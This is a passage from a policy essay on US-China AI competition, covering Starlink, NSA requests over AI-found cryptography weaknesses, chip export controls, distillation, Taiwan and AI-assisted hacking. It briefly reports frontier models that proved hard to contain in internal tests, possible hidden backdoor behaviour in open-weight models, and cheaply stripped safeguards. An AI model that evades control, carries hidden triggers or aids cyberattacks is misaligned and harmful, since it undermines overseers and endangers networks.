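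One businessman thus made a decision about nuclear escalation in another country's war, without a government's intelligence or accountability to voters. He may have been right to be cautious. Ukraine later attacked the fleet at Sevastopol many times, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This suggests he overestimated the danger, though Russian leaders might have reacted differently in 2022. Either way, a private veto can prevent escalation as well as weaken deterrence.

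Starlink also shows how a company can draw its government into a confrontation. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. Russia has not destroyed a Starlink satellite, but if it did, Washington would have to decide whether to treat an attack on SpaceX's property as an attack on the United States. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in 2026 raised a similar question.

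The American government gradually took more responsibility. In 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which gave it more say over what SpaceX provided. Russian troops meanwhile obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries, and both armies used the American company's network for at least two years before SpaceX and Ukraine blocked unregistered terminals in February 2026.

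### Who controls a strategic discovery

Unlike a refusal to sell, a discovery inside a company's laboratory may not be visible to the government. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the government that their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had then asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

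The companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

So far, the companies have made the main decisions. They chose to do the research, told the government, and publicly decided how far to comply with its reported request. They may have agreed to more in private, and the government could still try to compel them. But a request gives the government little control, and any other laboratory with a similar model might make the same discovery without telling anyone. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research partly because discoveries may not stay within one country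 or a few companies.

The effect on a rival is hard to predict. If the NSA had found the weaknesses itself, it might have kept them secret and used them to read foreign messages. Chinese officials now know that the weaknesses exist and can try to protect their own systems. But they know that the NSA has heard about the weaknesses too, and they cannot tell whether it asked for a pause to protect the public or to keep an advantage. A government that suspects a rival can read its military orders may trust its command network less in a crisis, even if the suspicion is wrong.

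Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) described another kind of hidden capability. It reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

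If American companies keep their best systems for internal use, their executives and staff will decide what to do with the capabilities that rivals fear most. Chinese analysts who rely on public models may then underestimate the American lead. The American government may also know less than it would like, because the early access in the June executive order is voluntary and may never apply to a model that no outside partner receives.

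### How far China directs its companies

China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later took charge of a commission to oversee it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Formally, a Chinese company has much less room to refuse than Anthropic had.

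In practice, the state directs its companies unevenly. In a 2021 report for CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned Americans against treating the policy's ambitions as achievements, because bureaucracy and established state-owned suppliers kept many private firms out of military work. Later evidence suggests that these barriers have fallen somewhat. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were among the leading winners, but many other suppliers were young companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won contracts much as American suppliers do, which is some evidence that Beijing does not simply command the whole industry.

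DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its success in early 2025 did not come from a state research programme. The Chinese authorities took a close interest afterwards, and press reports that year described restrictions on some employees' foreign travel. The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to do so, but repeated technical failures led it to go back to Nvidia's chips for training and use Huawei's only for running the model.

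Beijing is better than Washington at stopping companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech. He had no realistic prospect of bringing a court challenge like Anthropic's in the United States.

China is probably better able than the United States to make its companies keep a promise of restraint, since that mainly requires the power to stop people, but it is less able to prove that they have kept it. Anyone in Beijing can read Lin's 59-page order, which describes how the Pentagon obtains and tests Claude and what the Pentagon demanded from its supplier. Americans are unlikely ever to see an equivalent document about DeepSeek. Beijing itself may not always know what models its companies have,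 because its registration rules exempt purely internal ones.

Tighter control also makes denial less believable. If a Chinese company's AI attacked an American network by accident, Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered the attack, because American officials believe that Beijing controls its companies. China's government could then suffer for its reputation for control, which is only partly accurate.

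### Whether state control would steady rivals

Some Americans want their government to take a much larger role. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government that ran the leading laboratories would learn of their discoveries at once, and no supplier could refuse to serve it. In the earlier example, one state laboratory with a 95 per cent chance of complying would replace five companies with a 77 per cent chance of all complying. Rivals would also know whom to hold responsible for an accident.

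But that calculation assumes that the government wants to keep its promise. State ownership of the laboratory reduces the danger of unauthorised acts, but it would also make it easier for a government to break its promise deliberately, since no company could refuse, sue or warn the public.

State-run AI development would hide more than company development does. British government mathematicians invented the main idea behind modern internet encryption in the early 1970s, and their agency kept it secret until 1997. Academics in the United States discovered it independently and published it within a few years. If AI research became as secret, rivals would lose the published papers, public models and conversations with employees from which they now learn a good deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI partly because they expected China to see it as a bid for dominance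 and respond.

State control would reassure a rival government that mainly feared a reckless company, but it would alarm one that mainly feared American domination. Beijing has more reason to fear domination as long as American leaders say that whoever gets superintelligence first will win, so a full government takeover would probably make the rivalry more dangerous.

The present American arrangement does little to reassure a rival either. The government can block a model's export, blacklist a supplier and ask for a pause in research, but the rival cannot predict when it will do so. A narrower law could help if it required companies to report a short list of discoveries, such as a way to break military encryption or locate submarines, and gave the government a defined power to halt research into them. Washington could then make promises about that research and enforce them, while companies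 could still publish most of their work and decline military contracts.

Such a law would still leave Beijing wondering what the NSA did with the reports. For cryptography, a partial answer is to help everyone move to codes without the weakness. Messages the NSA had already recorded would remain exposed, but new ones would be protected from both the NSA and criminals.

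## Whether lightly regulated and state-directed technology systems can coexist

The American and Chinese governments manage AI differently, but their industries depend on each other. Chinese companies train models on American chips and on the outputs of American models, while American companies build products on Chinese models that they download for free. Coexistence has three conditions, and the two systems could meet one but not another. Both systems have to survive economically, each government has to tolerate the security risk of the other's technology, and each country has to keep out harm that starts in the other.

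### Two mixed systems

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes three ways of governing technology: an American model led by the market, a Chinese model led by the state, and a European model built around citizens' rights. Each government tries to spread its model abroad while struggling with powerful companies at home. Europe can spread its model without leading in the technology because companies often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

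The American and Chinese systems both combine state direction with private initiative. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had decided, company by company, how many advanced American chips Chinese firms could buy, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Meanwhile Moonshot AI, a private start-up in Beijing, publishes its Kimi models for anyone to download.

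Washington's chip policy also shows the struggle between governments and companies that Bradford describes. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the government eased its rules on selling China the H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range AI chip (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

### Arguments for and against coexistence

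Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that lightly regulated and state-directed systems can coexist. He notes that countries have long regulated genetically modified crops, gene editing and stem-cell research differently, without a single global treaty. In his view, an unsafe self-driving car in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage that local law can deal with. He would reserve cooperation for dangers that cross borders, such as models that help people make biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. For these, he proposes shared research and incident reports rather than identical laws.

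The crop example only partly supports him. Most countries, though not the United States, have joined the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders. Governments kept their own rules for domestic farming, but many still wanted a common rule for what crossed the border.

The two systems also serve the same customers, and neither government says it wants a complete break. After the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said the United States did not want to decouple economically from China. "We just need to de-risk," he said. De-risking means reducing dependence in sensitive areas while keeping ordinary trade. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods, AsiaOne reported.

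Three groups doubt that lightly regulated and state-directed technology systems can coexist for long. People who want to separate the systems for security reasons think that depending on a rival's technology lets the rival spy on or coerce the country that uses it. Safety advocates argue that the country with the weakest safeguards sets the risk for everyone, because a dangerous model released in one place soon becomes available everywhere. Others expect the more heavily regulated system to fall behind until it has to drop its rules or accept a subordinate role. These groups want incompatible remedies: the first wants less trade, the second more shared regulation, and the third less regulation of any kind.

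American policy gives another reason to doubt that the two systems can coexist. Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that if AI is a race whose winner dominates the world, separate American and Chinese systems can only be temporary. A government that believes this may trade with its rival for now without accepting that the rival's system will survive.

### Economic survival

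Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind American ones under much stricter rules, which is evidence against the expectation that the more regulated system will fail. Chinese models are also used abroad. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, Chan told Congress.

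*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that by early September Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 19 weeks in a row. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, so price matters a great deal there. Its usage figures exclude most people and companies that use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably overstate China's share.

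Chan notes that American companies still earn far more from their models. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which they bear with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Some of these developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, so the period of lowest prices may be ending. The Chinese companies' popularity shows that people want their models, but it does not yet show that the companies could survive without state support.

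Chips are a harder test of economic coexistence, because both governments have interfered with trade in them. The figures below are for Nvidia's H200, and the first two rows also cover a comparable chip from AMD.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties | More than 3.4 million |
| Washington had approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Were waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
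| Had reached several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

Washington approved about a quarter of what the companies wanted to sell, and few of those chips reached China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

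Bessent attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips. Orders were few because Beijing, according to Reuters, had withheld approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. The Chinese government was evidently willing to slow its own AI companies to make them less dependent on the United States.

Export controls can encourage the same choice. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed China into a national effort to make its own chips. Chinese factories still cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older equipment, which produces more defective chips and raises costs. Chan doesn't expect individual Chinese chips to match the best American ones for the foreseeable future, but he expects them to be good enough for China's AI industry to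 keep advancing.

### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have also made up for scarce chips by distilling stronger models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how the developers reached American models through resellers that hid who the customer was, and calls distillation the core of the developers' strategy.

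China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes a position between the two governments. He thinks Chinese companies committed large-scale fraud but made much of their progress through their own engineering. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. He would therefore impose sanctions for the fraud but not for the technique.

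The dates in the agencies' advisory give some reason to prefer Fedasiuk's account. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have combined evidence about later versions or may hold stronger secret evidence. Still, the published list does not establish that copying was the main reason for R1's success.

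Copying could do more economic damage to the American system, which relies on private investors, than to a state-directed one. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a cheap imitation appears. The developer makes a profit of $2 billion if the imitation takes seven months, but loses $1 billion if it takes four.

The agencies advise American companies that suspect copying to alter their answers subtly, so that the copier gains less. This may work, but it is also a mild form of sabotage. A company that guessed wrong would give worse answers to an honest customer, and a Chinese developer that discovered altered answers might wonder what else Americans had put into its training data.

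The American and Chinese systems can probably both survive economically. American companies have more money and better chips, while Chinese companies have cheap models, state support and a large home market. Separation makes both sides poorer, since China trains on weaker chips and Nvidia loses sales. At $30,000 each, the chips waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. The main risk to coexistence is that one side's lead begins to grow by itself, which could make the other side's products obsolete faster than it could improve them.

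### Living with a rival's technology

The House committees compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI models will be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them until customers no longer know where they came from.

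A company that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can run it on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, and Beijing cannot switch it off. Beijing could withhold the next version, which would matter to a company that needed to keep up. The model might also contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, that ordinary tests would miss. It is therefore reasonable to keep Chinese models out of power grids and military systems, but this danger hardly justifies banning them from low-risk uses such as restaurant bookings.

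Chinese officials have similar fears about American models. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, without alleging that anyone had used them against China (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). But he listed a political danger first, warning that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread rumours and threaten the country's institutions and ideology, a fear that better cybersecurity would not remove.

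In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments can use other countries' dependence on global networks against them. These networks, such as those for bank payments, tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut a rival off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

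The two effects can conflict, as they did over Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this route. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers to a data centre anywhere in the world must now get an American licence if it serves Chinese companies above a threshold of computing power equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but American companies are exempt from that requirement if they file monthly reports.

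A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on a supplier that Washington can question or order to stop. If the company moves its work to Huawei chips in China, Washington loses both powers. The November rule uses the power to cut off supply in a way that weakens Washington's ability to gather information, although the monthly reports preserve some of that ability.

China's chokepoint is rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China began to restrict exports of some of them in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls that October. A few weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the expansion for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. In November 2026 China prolonged its suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne,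 *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Its separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony ends on 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), an article from The Conversation, warned that the return of the controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. The mutual threat is a little like deterrence, and it produced a truce in 2025. But unlike a nuclear threat, it weakens over time, because a threatened customer immediately starts looking for another supplier. A government may therefore be tempted to use it early, before the customer finds one and the threat loses force. Extending the suspension for only short periods adds another danger, because it could lapse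 during a military crisis and look like part of an attack.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan is the most important case of this dependence. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200. By most estimates, Taiwan produces about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC has started production in Arizona, but most of its leading factories are still in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm.

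Some Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield". On this view, China will not invade because a war would wreck factories its economy needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. China could not simply capture the factories either. They need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and engineers willing to work, so they might soon stop producing under occupation.

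The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade discourages war when a government expects the trade to continue, but that a government expecting to be cut off has less to lose by fighting. In 1941 Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. After Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japanese leaders saw their reserves shrinking and attacked in December.

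Chip controls could have a similar, weaker effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking Taiwan is worth 400 to China, but that China would lose 300 from the fighting and another 200 from lost chip supplies. Invading would leave China 100 worse off, so it holds back. If American controls have already removed 150 of the 200, China has only 50 in supplies left to lose, and invading would leave it 50 better off. China still buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, so a good part of the deterrent remains, but American controls and Chinese self-sufficiency are both weakening it.

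The same factories are also a tempting target. A government that wanted to slow American AI could blockade Taiwan without attacking American soil. Existing American data centres would keep running, but few new chips would reach them. If the United States had five times as much computing power as China, and China doubled its own with domestic chips in a year when the United States could add none, the American advantage would fall to two and a half times. Taiwan is therefore a possible target for the kind of sabotage that MAIM envisages, and the United States might fight over it.

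Taiwan's chip industry probably makes a deliberate invasion less likely for now, because everyone would suffer and the invader couldn't be sure of capturing anything useful. It also raises the stakes of any crisis that begins for other reasons. More factories in Arizona, Japan and Europe would make Taiwan a less valuable target, but might also leave it fearing that others had less reason to defend it.

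### CoCom and peaceful coexistence

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies controlled technology exports to a rival system through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, Japan and most NATO countries, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each could object to another's request for an exception. No treaty bound them, so they had to agree among themselves and enforce the lists under their own laws.

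CoCom slowed the flow of technology but did not stop it. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though some had become quieter before the machines arrived. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Copying gave them working machines and software, but it committed Soviet industry to following a design that IBM was already improving. Chinese AI companies are in a better position because they invent as well as copy.

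In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who promoted "peaceful coexistence", told his party that war between capitalism and communism was not inevitable. He still expected communism to win through economic competition. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis followed, so accepting that two economic systems could exist side by side did little for crisis stability. Secure retaliatory forces and agreements such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did more to keep crises from turning into war.

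The Cold War precedent is weakest on trade. In 1979, a record year, the United States and the Soviet Union traded goods worth about $4.5 billion, or roughly $20 billion in today's money, compared with about $580 billion between the United States and China in 2024. Cutting off the Soviet Union cost Western companies little, while a similar break with China would harm many of them. The Soviet Union had some leverage as a supplier of manganese, which steelmakers need, but when it sharply reduced exports to the United States in 1949, the Americans turned to other suppliers. It never supplied software that Western companies built into their products.

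CoCom also controlled goods that customs officers could stop at a border, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model in minutes. And neither Cold War power got its most important technology from factories in territory that the other claimed.

The two systems pass the security test, with qualifications. Each government tolerates the other's technology in much of ordinary commerce but tries to exclude it from armed forces and essential networks. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of October Washington had preferred procurement limits and technical defences to a general ban on those models. The arrangement could last for years if the two governments agreed on the limits of the sensitive areas. But each keeps expanding them, and the truce on minerals depends on extensions of a few weeks or months.

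### Keeping harm out

The safety advocates' argument depends on whether a dangerous capability can spread from one system to the other. Hacking is the best current test, because models can already do it and attackers already use them for it.

In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in an assessment of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By September an American developer had reported that a newer open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The House committees that describe this finding add that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing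 power.

Moonshot said in October that it had removed hacking material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

On 8 December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its new simulated company networks. Kimi completed a full attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. The result still suggests that removing some training data is not enough.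 Moonshot may nevertheless have kept its promise not to extend the frontier, because its model only matched it.

In this case, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States but has laxer safeguards. Its rules concentrate on services for its own public and on chatbot output, and they have not stopped companies from publishing models that can hack. The United States has few binding rules but restricted foreign access to Mythos in June. Beijing began to respond in October, when it proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and to restrict AI tools that find software flaws (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). How much this would help depends on whether the final rules cover general models that can also hack.

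The danger has already appeared outside laboratories, in real attacks. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of cheap and capable open models (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

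Closed American models have not kept attackers out either. The same British agency blamed both open models and illegal resellers of access to AI models, and hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude in 2025. Chan warns that a careful attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to recognise the attack. Stricter rules in one country would not prevent this.

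A country that restricts its own best models gains time. The AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. If the leading developers used their models to find flaws and warned the owners of the affected systems, and owners repaired half of the remaining flaws every three months, about 40 per cent would still be open after four months and 20 per cent after seven. If owners took a year to repair half, two-thirds would remain open after seven months, and the restriction would have achieved much less. Attackers are succeeding with old weaknesses, so the slower rate is probably more realistic for many organisations.

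By this last test, coexistence is failing for cyberattacks. Neither country can keep out harm from a model that anyone can download, even with a complete trade embargo. As Castro argues, national rules can still handle most other harms, such as those from a biased hiring program or an unsafe car. For the few that cross borders, the two governments need at least a common practice on what companies test before they publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

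The American and Chinese governments also need to avoid blaming each other for attacks by third parties. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state use DeepSeek, and that their attacks more than doubled after they adopted AI. But criminals everywhere use Chinese models too. Suppose that 30 per cent of serious attacks on American networks come from the Chinese state, that its hackers use a Chinese model 80 per cent of the time, and that everyone else does so 60 per cent of the time. Finding that an attacker used a Chinese model then raises the chance that the Chinese state was responsible only from 30 to about 36 per cent. An American official who treated the use of a Chinese model as proof would be wrong nearly two times out of three, and in a crisis over Taiwan that mistake could start the retaliation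 both governments want to avoid.
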